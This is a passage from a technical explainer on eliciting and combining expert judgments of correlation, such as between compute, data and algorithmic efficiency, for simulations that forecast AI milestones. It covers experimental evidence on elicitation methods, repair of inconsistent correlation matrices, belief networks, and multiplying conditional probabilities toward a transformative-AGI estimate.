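expected percentile of efficiency = 0.5 + rank correlation × (percentile of compute − 0.5)

In their example, a man is at the 70th percentile for height, and an expert puts his weight at the 60th percentile. The rank correlation is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 between the normals. But the wording of the question matters, because under a Gaussian copula the same answer implies a correlation of 0.48 if the expert gave the median percentile for men of that height and 0.62 if the expert gave the average.

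Finally, a forecaster can ask how likely two cases are to rank in the same order. For height and weight, Clemen and Reilly's question is: if man A weighs less than man B, what is the chance that A is also shorter? Twice this chance minus 1 is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares pairs of cases. This step needs no copula. Under a Gaussian copula,

r = sin(π × tau / 2)

so a chance of 0.70 gives a tau of 0.40 and again a correlation of 0.59.

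It can be hard to find two cases to compare. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an endangered tree frog with only one population, where the expert would have to imagine two populations at different temperatures. Forecasts for 2030 have the same problem because there is only one 2030. Comparing two AI companies instead, to see whether the one with more compute also has the more efficient algorithms, would measure how the inputs vary between companies in the same year. Rich companies may lead in both even if a worldwide surge in compute would not improve algorithms.

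For each question, the table gives the answer that would imply a correlation of 0.59. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median.

| The expert states | Correlation r of the normals | Main assumption | Answer if r = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 2 × sin(π × rank correlation / 6) | Gaussian copula | 0.57 |
| Point on the verbal scale | (point − 4)/3, then as for a rank correlation | Evenly spaced labels, Gaussian copula | 5.7, so 6 in practice |
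| Chance P that efficiency beats its median if compute does | sin(π × (P − 0.5)) | Gaussian copula | 0.70 |
| New median of efficiency (percentile q) when compute is at percentile c | Φ⁻¹(q) / Φ⁻¹(c) | Gaussian copula | 72nd percentile if compute is at the 84th |
| Chance P that two cases rank in the same order | sin(π × (P − 0.5)) | Gaussian copula, comparable cases | 0.70 |

Less commonly, an expert estimates the share of variance in one quantity that the other explains. When both are normal, this share is the square of the correlation, so 35% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59. An expert can also estimate how much narrower the range for efficiency would become if compute were known. Van Dorp asked this kind of question about shipyard tasks. On the normal scale, a correlation of 0.59 narrows the range by only 19%, so experts who think in ranges may be surprised at how little a fairly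 strong correlation helps them predict.

### What experiments have found

Clemen and colleagues ran two experiments and found that asking directly for the correlation worked better than five other methods. The direct answers were more accurate, varied less from person to person, and were not prone to mathematical contradictions. Participants also found the question easier. According to the 2017 review, the participants were MBA students with basic training in statistics, and the pairs included height and weight, individual stocks, and stocks and market indices, for which the true correlations can be calculated.

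In the review, conditional probabilities came fourth of the six methods for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are in the bottom 30% of their ranges, were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. The question about two cases did reasonably well and rarely produced contradictions. The verbal scale also did well, despite its crude conversion.

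In an earlier pilot study in November 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students how strongly three pairs of monthly financial returns moved together, using a direct estimate, a conditional percentile and the question about two cases. The true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The review lists this study among those that found direct estimates more accurate and more consistent.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) set a harder task and got a less clear result in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*. Nine graduate students and five researchers in the Netherlands judged how sulfur dioxide emissions from five groups of power plants relate to fine-particle pollution at a site in Alabama. They received two datasets a week before a half-day workshop. One came from a model fitted to real measurements. For the other, the experimenters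 changed the strength of the correlations and made one of them negative.

Half of the group answered exceedance questions about the real data and direct questions about the altered data, and the other half did the reverse. The exceedance questions asked for counts, starting with how many of the samples with above-median emissions at one location also had above-median pollution. Later questions added conditions on more locations, up to all five at once. The direct questions asked for one rank correlation and then for the ratios of the others to it.

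Each combination of method and dataset produced 49 estimates, seven from each of seven people. The average errors were:

| | Direct correlation and ratios | Exceedance probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Altered data | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Only the 0.23 differed significantly from the rest, so direct questions did better where the relationships made physical sense and no better where the experimenters had changed them. Perhaps the participants drew on what they knew about pollution as much as on the data. Errors of 0.4 or more are also large in absolute terms, since someone could estimate a true correlation of 0.6 as 0.2. But most of these correlations were between two quantities with others held fixed, which are harder to judge than correlations between two quantities alone.

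Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also compared each person's full set of correlations with the true set, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Exceedance questions did slightly better, with average distances of 0.49 against 0.52 on the real data and 0.69 against 0.75 on the altered data, but the differences were not significant. The distance is especially sensitive to answers close to perfect correlation, so one such answer can outweigh several good ones.

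Results varied far more between individuals than between methods. Among the seven people who answered direct questions about the real data, the distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.91. Skill at estimating single quantities did not reliably carry over to judging how quantities move together. The participant with by far the best calibration score, which measures how well stated ranges match the true values, had distances of 0.88 and 0.91, among the worst in the experiment. The later rainfall study found the same mismatch, according to the 2017 review. A good record of forecasting individual AI milestones is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge how the milestones are related.

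### Why the results conflict

The conflict comes partly from what participants already knew. Business students have some idea how closely stocks follow the market, and nearly everyone has seen that tall people tend to be heavier. According to the 2018 chapter, differences in statistical training and in the complexity of the relationships may explain why some researchers recommend direct questions and others consider them unreliable. Feedback matters too. Weather forecasters, who often find out how their correlation estimates turned out, became good at making them, and participants in a simulation game also learned from regular feedback.

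Studies also differ in their questions and in how they score the answers. In an experiment by Revie and colleagues, described in the 2017 review, participants judged pairs such as male and female life expectancy. In the best technique tested, participants said how their expectation of one quantity would change given a value for the other, and their new 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles measured the remaining uncertainty. This is closer to asking for a conditional median than to asking for a correlation directly. Which method performs best can also depend on whether researchers score individual correlations or the whole set, as in the pollution study.

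In 1982, Gokhale and Press showed people scatterplots and asked them to estimate the correlation. Clemen and Reilly cite the result as evidence that people with statistical training can do this reasonably well, but the 2017 review cites it as evidence that even trained statisticians find it difficult. What counts as reasonably accurate depends on the purpose. An error that ruins a precise risk calculation may hardly matter in a forecast with a range of ten years.

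The 2017 review found 53 case studies in which analysts asked experts about dependence. The analysts most often asked for conditional probabilities, the form that did badly with the business students. They seem to have done so mainly for convenience, because about 61% of the models were Bayesian networks, which use arrows to show which variables influence which, and many of these take conditional probabilities as inputs.

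AI forecasters have no long record of paired outcomes to learn from, and they get feedback on a forecast for 2030 only once. Direct questions work best when experts have a long record and repeated feedback, so the case for asking directly is weaker in AI than in the stock-market experiments. However, no experiment establishes that another form of question would do better.

It makes sense to use at least two forms of question. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found in *Multiple Methods* that averaging across experts and across forms of question can each improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. Suppose the expert who answered 0.70 to the exceedance question also states a rank correlation of 0.40. That converts to a correlation of 0.42 between the normals, and averaging it with the 0.59 implied by the exceedance answer gives 0.50. Before averaging, the forecaster can tell the expert that a rank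 correlation of 0.40 implies an exceedance probability of 0.64. The expert may then want to revise one of the answers.

### Errors in judging dependence

People often mistake the chance of X given Y for the chance of Y given X. Doctors make this error when they treat the chance that a sick patient tests positive as the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick. Experts could make the same mistake about AI milestones. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AI can run a software project by 2032, a 20% chance that a household robot exists by then, and a 95% chance of the software system if the robot exists. The chance of the robot if the software system exists is then only 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.80, or about 24%.

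Mistaking a conditional probability for its reverse does no harm when both thresholds are medians. Each quantity is above its median half the time, so the chance that efficiency is above its median given that compute is above its median equals the chance that compute is above its median given that efficiency is. The same is true at any other percentile if both thresholds use it, which is a good reason to ask about matching percentiles instead of milestones with very different probabilities.

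Asking for the conditional probability in both directions also lets the forecaster check whether the expert is reading causes into correlations. People tend to give a higher conditional probability when the condition looks like a cause. The 2018 chapter describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two are equally likely. 75 people said so, but 69 chose the girl and only 21 chose the mother. An AI expert who thinks of compute as the cause of algorithmic progress might likewise give 0.75 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. At the medians the two probabilities must be equal, so the forecaster should ask the expert to settle on one number.

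The forecaster should also ask what else could produce the correlation. Compute and efficiency could both be high in 2030 because investment stayed strong, even if neither affects the other. An expert who considers only the direct effect will miss this and answer too low. An expert with a vivid causal story may also overlook futures in which it fails. The chapter recommends working through the experts' reasoning before asking for numbers, prompting them for alternative scenarios, and including experts with different backgrounds.

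Mistaking a joint probability for a conditional one can reverse the sign of the correlation. In the example, the chance that both compute and efficiency are above their medians is 0.35. If the expert gives this figure in answer to the conditional question, the formula gives a correlation of −0.45 instead of 0.59. The error should be less likely if the expert is asked to imagine 100 futures in which compute is above their median estimate and say in how many of them efficiency is too. A forecaster should question any answer below 50 unless the expert really expects one input to be low when the other is high.

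People tend to make a different error when estimating conditional medians. They carry over the same percentile from one quantity to the other and forget that the relationship is imperfect. If weight and height have a correlation of 0.5, a man one standard deviation above average in weight should be only half a standard deviation above average in height, but people guess closer to one. In the AI example, if compute is at its 90th percentile, a correlation of 0.59 puts the new median for efficiency at the 77th percentile. An expert who answers with the 85th percentile implies a correlation of 0.81.

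Other experiments have found that people revise probabilities too little when they get new information. An expert who does this will give an exceedance probability too close to 0.50, which makes the correlation too low. The two errors could bias answers to different questions in opposite directions, which is another reason to use more than one form of question.

Memory can distort all of the forms. People judging whether two things go together give too much weight to cases in which both happened. An AI researcher may easily recall a year in which a huge training run and a new algorithm appeared together. Years in which only one appeared, or neither did, are equally relevant but easier to forget. People may also see a correlation because they expected one, as medical experts did in a 1969 study of symptoms and personality traits. Listing examples of all four combinations before giving a number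 may help.

### Three meanings of correlation among experts

A forecaster who says that expert views on two milestones are correlated can mean three different things. Only dependence within a single expert's beliefs is relevant to the simulation. An expert's beliefs are dependent in this sense if learning that compute is high would change the expert's probabilities for efficiency. The 2017 review treats dependence as a property of a person's beliefs, so two experts with different knowledge can reasonably disagree about it.

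Experts may give similar answers or make similar mistakes, which affects how much a second opinion adds and so how a forecaster should weight them. Their agreement does not show whether two inputs or milestones move together, since two experts may agree completely that compute and efficiency are independent. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured dependence between experts in judgments collected at Delft University of Technology. They found less than one might have supposed, but noted that more sensitive measures might reveal more. AI forecasters who read the same reports and discuss the same models could well be more alike.

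Correlation across survey answers describes whether people who give late dates for one event also give late dates for another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019. Respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. Each also forecast three narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Many of the dates are now obsolete, but the pattern in the answers is still useful.

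Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between when respondents expected an AI milestone and when they expected human-level AI. They compared people who had forecast the same milestone, using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents. The log of the time to the milestone rose by 0.067 (standard error 0.165) for each unit increase in the log of the time to human-level AI. Respondents who expected human-level AI to take twice as long therefore put the milestone about 5% further away on average. The 95% interval runs from 16% nearer to 31% further away, which rules out a close link across respondents but not a modest one.

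This evidence does not justify entering a correlation of zero in a simulation. Suppose four researchers give medians for a milestone and human-level AI of 5 and 20 years, 5 and 60, 15 and 20, and 15 and 60. The correlation across the four is zero, yet each researcher may be convinced that if the milestone takes twice as long as expected, human-level AI will too. Survey respondents forecast each event separately, so their answers could not show whether they held such beliefs.

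Experts' dates for two events can also be correlated even if the experts consider the events unrelated. Some people are more optimistic than others about technology in general, so they give earlier dates for everything. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents asked for the year in which human-level AI would reach a given probability gave earlier dates than those asked for its probability by a given year. If each respondent in a survey got one of these wordings for both events, the wording alone could make the answers correlated.

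Beliefs and survey answers do meet when a simulation draws one expert at random in each run and uses that expert's distributions. For any two durations,

covariance in the simulation = average covariance within the experts' beliefs + covariance of the experts' means

Suppose every expert believes that the dates of tasks A and B are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The experts' means for A have a standard deviation of 1 year, and an expert whose mean for A is a year later than average also has a mean for B that is a year later than average. The simulated dates then have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 for each task, so their correlation is 0.2, although every expert believes it is zero.

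In the 2019 survey, differences between respondents would add little correlation of this kind. Most of it may come from each respondent's own beliefs, which a survey can measure by adding one question: "If this milestone takes longer than your median estimate, what is the chance that human-level AI also takes longer than your median estimate for it?"

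## Turning partial expert answers into a consistent joint distribution

A simulation with ten uncertain quantities needs a correlation for each of the 45 pairs, but few experts will answer questions about all 45. The answers experts do give can also contradict one another.

### Answers that cannot all be true

Suppose an expert gives a correlation of 0.8 between compute and algorithmic efficiency, 0.8 between compute and data, and −0.2 between efficiency and data. Each answer is possible by itself, but the three are impossible together, because two quantities that both follow compute closely cannot move in opposite directions. *Sensitivity Analysis in Nonrandomized Longitudinal Mediation Analysis* gives the condition that any three correlations must meet:

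r₁₂² + r₁₃² + r₂₃² − 2 × r₁₂ × r₁₃ × r₂₃ ≤ 1

If two of them are 0.8, the third must lie between 0.28 and 1. The expert's answers make the left side 1.58.

To see what goes wrong, scale each quantity to a standard deviation of 1 and consider efficiency plus data minus compute. The expert's answers give it a variance of

1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.2) − 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6

A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. A table of correlations, or correlation matrix, is therefore valid only if no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite. Software checks this by computing the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of certain weighted sums. Here one eigenvalue is −0.24, so the matrix is invalid.

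Correlations that are consistent within every set of three tasks can still be inconsistent overall. Suppose four tasks compete for the same chips, and an expert gives each pair a correlation of −0.4. Any three of the tasks could have these correlations, but all four could not. If each variable is scaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of all four would have a variance of 4 + 12 × (−0.4) = −0.8, and a variance cannot be negative.

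*Actuarial Risk Matrices* (2016) lists common reasons why a matrix fails, including rounding, numbers taken from different models, a mix of rank and ordinary correlations, and cautious adjustments to single entries. A forecaster who asks different experts about different pairs is likely to run into the same problems.

### Repairing a matrix

The usual repair replaces the matrix with the nearest valid one, meaning the one with the smallest total squared change. Exactly one such matrix always exists, according to *The Nearest Correlation Matrix* (2013), and an algorithm can find it by alternately removing negative variances and resetting each quantity's correlation with itself to 1. *What Is a Correlation Matrix* (2020) describes versions of this repair that hold some entries fixed or give them more weight. It also describes shrinking, which mixes the faulty matrix with a valid one. The table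 shows how three repairs change the expert's answers.

| | Compute and efficiency | Compute and data | Efficiency and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Nearest valid matrix | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| Nearest, with both compute answers fixed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shrinking toward independence | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.16 |

Using the nearest matrix changes all three answers, including any that the expert was sure of. Holding the two compute answers fixed reverses the sign of the third. If a forecast depended on the sum of the three quantities, the standard deviation of that sum would be 2.6 with the compute answers held fixed and 2.3 with either of the other repairs.

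All three repaired matrices are also only just valid, because in each some weighted sum of the variables has zero variance. This implies that anyone who knew efficiency and data could calculate compute without error, which no expert believes. Insurers avoid this problem by requiring the smallest eigenvalue to stay above a positive limit, according to *Explicit solutions to correlation matrix completion problems* (Georgescu, Higham and Peters, 2018).

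*Correcting Non Positive Definite Correlation Matrices* mentions a method by Kurowicka and Cooke that changes only the correlations that make the matrix invalid. Which correlations it changes can depend on the order in which we accept them. If we accept the two compute answers first, the correlation between data and efficiency has to rise from −0.2 to 0.28. If we accept the −0.2 and the correlation between compute and efficiency first, the correlation between compute and data has to fall from 0.8 to 0.43.

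It is better to point out a contradiction during the interview, because only the expert can say which answer is wrong. Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2024) did this with five experts on building ventilation in *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*. When an answer was impossible given the earlier ones, the expert saw the valid range and could change that answer or an earlier one. Experts who gave high correlations had to revise several times, and one complained that the limits made it hard to express what experience had taught them.

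### Structures that rule out contradictions

A forecaster can instead ask for numbers that always produce a valid matrix, for example by deriving every correlation from a few common factors, as the chip designers did. *Computing a Nearest Correlation Matrix with Factor Structure* gives the general form for quantities scaled to a variance of 1. The matrix is valid as long as each quantity's squared weights add up to no more than 1. Ten quantities with two factors need 20 weights instead of 45 correlations. However, using few factors limits the possible patterns of correlation. With a single factor, if two of the correlations among three quantities are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.64, although a valid matrix could have any value from 0.28 to 1.

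A vine builds the joint distribution from pairs and conditional pairs. It starts with ordinary correlations between some of the pairs, then adds correlations that remain between two quantities once a third is known, then once a third and fourth are known, and so on. For three jointly normal quantities, Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen, in *Eliciting Conditional and Unconditional Rank Correlations from Conditional Probabilities*, give the formula

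r₂₃ = r₁₂ × r₁₃ + k × √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²))

where k is the correlation between quantities 2 and 3 once quantity 1 is known. It can be anything from −1 to 1 whatever the other answers are. If r₁₂ and r₁₃ are both 0.8, then r₂₃ = 0.64 + 0.36k, which is where the limits of 0.28 and 1 come from.

A full vine on ten quantities still needs 45 numbers, but the forecaster can stop early and set the remaining conditional correlations to zero. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) does this with a canonical vine, which pairs one central quantity with all the others before moving on to the next. With compute at the center, nine questions cover its correlations with the other quantities, and eight more cover those of a second quantity given compute. The expert gives conditional medians and keeps assuming each supposed value for the rest of the interview, so they never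 have to disregard an earlier one.

Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, need even fewer numbers if many quantities have no direct link. The expert draws the arrows and gives each one a rank correlation. If several arrows lead to the same quantity, the first gets an ordinary rank correlation and the others get conditional ones. Any combination of values between −1 and 1 produces a consistent joint distribution. The arrows show direct influence, whereas those in a dependency network show the order of tasks.

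Experts can draw such a network quickly. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts how flood peaks in ten tributaries of the river Meuse are related. Each expert drew a network and put numbers on it within half an hour, using graphical software. But all ten quantities were river flows, and arrows between neighboring rivers are an obvious choice. Compute, data and research progress are less alike, so a network connecting them would probably take longer to draw.

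### Compute, data and efficiency in a belief network

Suppose the expert draws arrows from compute to data, because AI systems can generate training data, and from both compute and data to algorithmic efficiency. The expert has already given a median 2030 value for each. The interview then has three questions.

1. If compute is above its median, what is the chance that data is too? The expert says 0.60, which gives a correlation of sin(π × 0.10) = 0.31 under a Gaussian copula.
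2. If compute is above its median, what is the chance that efficiency is too? The expert says 0.70, which gives 0.59.
3. If compute and data are both above their medians, what is the chance that efficiency is too? The expert says 0.80.

Call the three answers P₁, P₂ and P₃. To use the last one, we first work out Q, the chance that efficiency is above its median if we know only that data is:

Q = 1 + 2 × P₁ × P₃ − P₁ − P₂ = 1 + 0.96 − 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.66

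The correlation between data and efficiency is then sin(π × 0.16) = 0.48. Their shared link with compute accounts for 0.18 of this, and the vine formula gives a correlation of 0.39 between them once compute is known.

The earlier answers limit the third one to between 0.50 and 1.00. An expert who thinks data has no direct effect on efficiency should answer about 0.715, slightly more than the 0.70 given for compute alone, because plentiful data is a sign that compute is well above its median. Most people can't judge a difference that small, so the forecaster should tell the expert this neutral answer as well as the limits. It may be best to do so only after the expert has answered, to avoid anchoring.

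Morales and colleagues put questions of this kind to an airline pilot who was also a safety researcher, to learn how six conditions, such as crosswind and the distance to the aircraft ahead, affect how often crews abandon a landing. The pilot chose the order of the conditions and answered seven questions in two and a half hours. The pilot put the chance of an above-median number of abandoned landings at 0.15 if the distance was above its median, and at 0.18 if the crosswind was also above its median. The second answer had to lie between 0 and 0.30. A conventional belief network that divides each quantity into intervals would have needed more than 1.2 million probabilities.

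By the last question, the pilot had to imagine all six conditions above their medians at once. In the air pollution experiment, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that errors tended to grow with the number of conditions, but only weakly (correlations between 0.06 and 0.35). An AI forecaster should probably ask about the most important inputs first and stop after two or three.

### Filling in what nobody answered

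Suppose the expert had answered the first two questions but not the third. Entering zero for the missing correlation can make the matrix invalid, as it would if the other two were 0.8. Even when zero is valid, it implies that something offsets the link through compute.

A better default is to assume that data and efficiency are independent once compute is known. The missing correlation is then the product of the other two, 0.31 × 0.59 = 0.18. Multiplying pairs is unreliable in larger matrices. In an insurance example from *Completing Correlation Matrices* (Georgescu and Higham, 2018), the product is 0.30 or 0.72 depending on which third risk is used, and 0.30 does not give a valid correlation matrix.

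They recommend the valid matrix with the largest determinant, which is also the one with maximum entropy for normal variables. Maximum entropy means adding as little information as possible beyond the answers given. In this matrix, every pair that nobody answered is independent once all the other quantities are known. If one group of quantities has known correlations with two other groups, and only the correlations between those two groups are missing, the formula is

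missing block = Bᵀ × A⁻¹ × C

where A holds the correlations within the first group, and B and C hold its correlations with the other two. In a larger insurance example by Georgescu and colleagues, this gave missing correlations of up to 0.39. Entering zeros and then finding the nearest valid matrix gave none above 0.02.

Maximum entropy and a belief network can fill the same gap differently. Suppose compute has a correlation of 0.6 with efficiency, the number of researchers has a correlation of 0.5 with efficiency, and nobody has said how compute and researchers are related. Maximum entropy gives them a correlation of 0.30, because it assumes no direct dependence and leaves them related only through efficiency. A belief network with arrows from both to efficiency, and no arrow between them, gives zero, because the missing arrow means the expert believes the two are unrelated. Neither interpretation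 of the missing answer is right if the expert ran out of time, so the forecaster should record why each answer is missing.

Georgescu and Higham warn that their method may be unrealistic because it adds no dependence of its own. AI inputs often share causes outside the model, such as investment, so the filled-in correlations will tend to be too low.

Sometimes no valid correlation matrix fits the experts' answers. Suppose four quantities form a ring, with correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 between neighbors, and the experts gave no correlations for the two opposite pairs. Checking the quantities three at a time finds no inconsistency, because every set of three is missing a correlation. But the three 0.9s require the fourth correlation to be at least about 0.22. Georgescu and colleagues cite a theorem that a valid matrix exists if every ring of four or more quantities has an answered correlation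 between two non-neighbors and every fully answered group is consistent.

### When the middle and the tails differ

All of these methods summarize each pair in one number. An expert may believe that two routes to a milestone are loosely related in ordinary conditions but would fail together in a severe chip shortage. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) describes a way to record such beliefs without choosing a copula in advance. The questions start at the medians and move toward the extremes, and each has only one condition:

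1. If A takes longer than its median, what is the chance that B does too? (0.70)
2. If A is above its 95th percentile, what is the chance that B is above its median? (0.90)
3. If B is above its 95th percentile, what is the chance that A is above its median? (0.90)
4. If A is above its 95th percentile, what is the chance that B is above its own? (0.40)

If A's percentiles run along one side of a square and B's along the other, the medians and 95th percentiles divide the square into nine rectangles. The four answers in parentheses determine the probability of each. Before each question, a linear program gives the range of possible answers by finding the smallest and largest values that a set of linear constraints allows. Here the last answer could be anything from 0 to 0.90. A Gaussian copula that fits the first answer would make it about 0.30, so the expert thinks joint disasters are more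 likely than that copula implies.

The expert can stop answering at any point. The method then chooses the distribution closest to independence that fits the answers. This distribution spreads the probability evenly within each rectangle. To sample from it, a computer picks a rectangle according to its probability and then a random point inside.

The procedure covers one pair of quantities at a time. A vine can combine the pairs, but ten quantities would require far too many questions. The procedure is most useful for the one or two pairs where very bad outcomes in both quantities would change the forecast. It has been applied to terrorism insurance, where an insurer needs to know whether attacks in different regions rise together. The method ensures that answers about the extremes are consistent, but they may still be inaccurate.

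### Combining several experts

The simplest way to combine experts is to average their correlation matrices. If each expert's matrix is valid, the average is too, because the variance it gives any weighted sum is an average of the experts' variances, none of which is negative. But as Morales-Nápoles and colleagues note, averaging may not preserve conditional independence. Suppose one expert gives correlations of 0.8 between compute and data, 0.8 between compute and efficiency, and 0.64 between data and efficiency, so that compute fully explains the link between data and efficiency. Another expert gives zero for all three. The averages are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.32. Compute now explains only 0.16 (0.40 × 0.40) of the 0.32, which leaves a direct link between data and efficiency that neither expert believes in.

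Averaging joint distributions avoids this by keeping each expert's view whole. A simulation can do this by drawing one expert at random for each run. The result also differs in the tails from averaging correlation matrices. Suppose two experts agree on the individual distributions of A and B, but one gives a correlation of 0.9 and the other gives 0. Both methods give an overall correlation of 0.45. But when A is above its 99th percentile, the chance that B is too is about 11% with the averaged matrix and more than a quarter when the simulation picks an expert at random. In the A, B, C example, picking an expert at random makes the expected merge date only about five weeks earlier.

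Either method can give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The dependence calibration score compares an expert's matrix R₁ with the true matrix R₂:

score = 1 − √(1 − (det R₁ × det R₂)^¼ / (det(½R₁ + ½R₂))^½)

For two quantities, the determinant (det) is 1 minus the squared correlation. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true correlation is 0.6, an expert who says 0.3 scores 0.85 and one who says 0.9 scores 0.67, so in this case overstating the correlation lowers the score more than understating it by the same amount.

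Morales-Nápoles and colleagues tested weighting in the air pollution experiment, and Rongen and colleagues tested it on the Meuse. Both teams left experts out of the weighted average if they fell below whichever cut-off gave the best result.

| | Best single expert | Equal weights | Weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, real data, direct questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Pollution, real data, exceedance questions | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
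| Pollution, altered data, direct questions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Pollution, altered data, exceedance questions | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| River floods | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Weighting looks valuable in three of the five rows, but the researchers tested it on the same correlations they had used to choose the weights and the cut-off, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. On the river data without a cut-off, weighting made almost no difference: weighted experts scored 0.437 and equally weighted experts scored 0.439.

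Rongen and colleagues also searched for the best possible weights and found that the lowest-scoring expert should get a large weight. That expert's correlations were too high and most of the others' were too low, so the errors canceled. Scoring each expert separately cannot reveal this. Weighting did help when the researchers added an imaginary bad expert. Ramousse and colleagues found the same when they added an imaginary expert who gave 0.95 for every pair. The equal-weight average's score fell more than twice as much as the weighted average's.

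The test questions are a harder problem in AI forecasting. Ramousse and colleagues had no data on ventilation systems, so they asked about rainfall at three Dutch weather stations, and they acknowledge that this tested the experts' grasp of probability and not their knowledge of buildings. An AI forecaster could ask how closely scores on two benchmarks move together across existing models. That is closer to the subject, but it is weak evidence of skill at judging inputs in 2030. On this evidence, it is reasonable to exclude experts who score no better than random matrices and to weight the rest equally. Rongen and colleagues used random matrices in this way to set a minimum score of 0.15 for their rivers.

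### When experts cannot say

If nobody can judge a correlation, the forecaster can compute the date for every valid value and report the range. Georgescu and Higham take this approach to the capital an insurer needs when two correlations are unknown. Their central estimate is £159 million, and the valid correlations give a range of £150 million to £167 million.

Suppose experts give C a correlation of 0.6 with both A and B but cannot say how A and B are related. That correlation must lie between −0.28 and 1. With normal durations, Clark's formulas give these results, in years:

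| Correlation of A and B | Expected finish of C | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.28 (lowest valid) | 8.3 | 5.2 to 11.4 |
| 0.36 (independent once C is known) | 7.9 | 4.6 to 11.2 |
| 1 (highest valid) | 7.0 | 3.5 to 10.5 |

The forecaster would report an expected finish between 7.0 and 8.3 years. This range is not a probability interval, because the forecaster hasn't specified which correlations are more likely. Ruling out negative correlations lowers the upper end to 8.1 years, as before. The last row is the relevant one for someone preparing for an early arrival, and it shows a 10% chance that C is done within 3.5 years.

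When several correlations are unknown, the earliest and latest dates need not occur where each correlation is at an extreme, particularly if the network contains both required tasks and alternative routes. The forecaster can then generate many valid correlation matrices by drawing the unknown conditional correlations of a vine at random, as Rongen and colleagues did for their benchmark, and run the simulation for each matrix with the same underlying random numbers. If the extremes matter, an optimizer is safer because random draws can miss them. Varying one unknown correlation at a time also shows which one moves the date most, and that is the one to ask the experts about.

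## The probability that every required step is done by a deadline

A simpler kind of forecast doesn't require estimating how long each step takes. The forecaster picks a year, lists the steps that a milestone requires, estimates the chance that each is done by then, and multiplies these chances. This gives a probability for that year instead of a distribution of dates. Correlation between the steps can change that probability by a factor of ten or more.

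### The multiplication rule

The exact rule for steps A, B and C is

P(all done) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer lists. It holds whatever the correlations are, because each probability already takes the success of the earlier steps into account. The usual mistake is to put in P(B) and P(C), the chances someone would give without knowing how the earlier steps turned out.

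With normal durations, A and B each have a 50% chance of being done by year 5, so multiplying the unconditional numbers gives 25%. At a correlation of 0.6, learning that A finished in time raises B's chance to 70%, and the chance that both are done is 35%. If a third such task is required, its chance is 79% once the other two have succeeded. The chance for all three is then 28%, compared with 12.5% under independence. The gap widens quickly as the list grows:

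| Number of steps, each with a 50% chance | Independent | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13% |

However strong the correlation, the total can never exceed the chance of the least likely step.

When steps follow one another, each step's probability should use the final deadline. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, the chances of finishing by year 7 are 84% for A, 90% for B given A, and 52% for C given both, which multiply to a 39% chance that C is done by then. Splitting the time into 5 years for A and B and 2 years for C gives only 28%, because it leaves out cases where a quick C makes up for a late A.

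### Transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to ten steps. Transformative AGI is artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
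|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
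| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The probability depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish transformative AGI from AI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven, and they put the chance of completing both of their software steps at 24%. The probability also depends on the deadline, and they give transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. If the same ten steps are needed, the geometric mean of the step probabilities rises from 58% for their earlier deadline to 91% for 2100.

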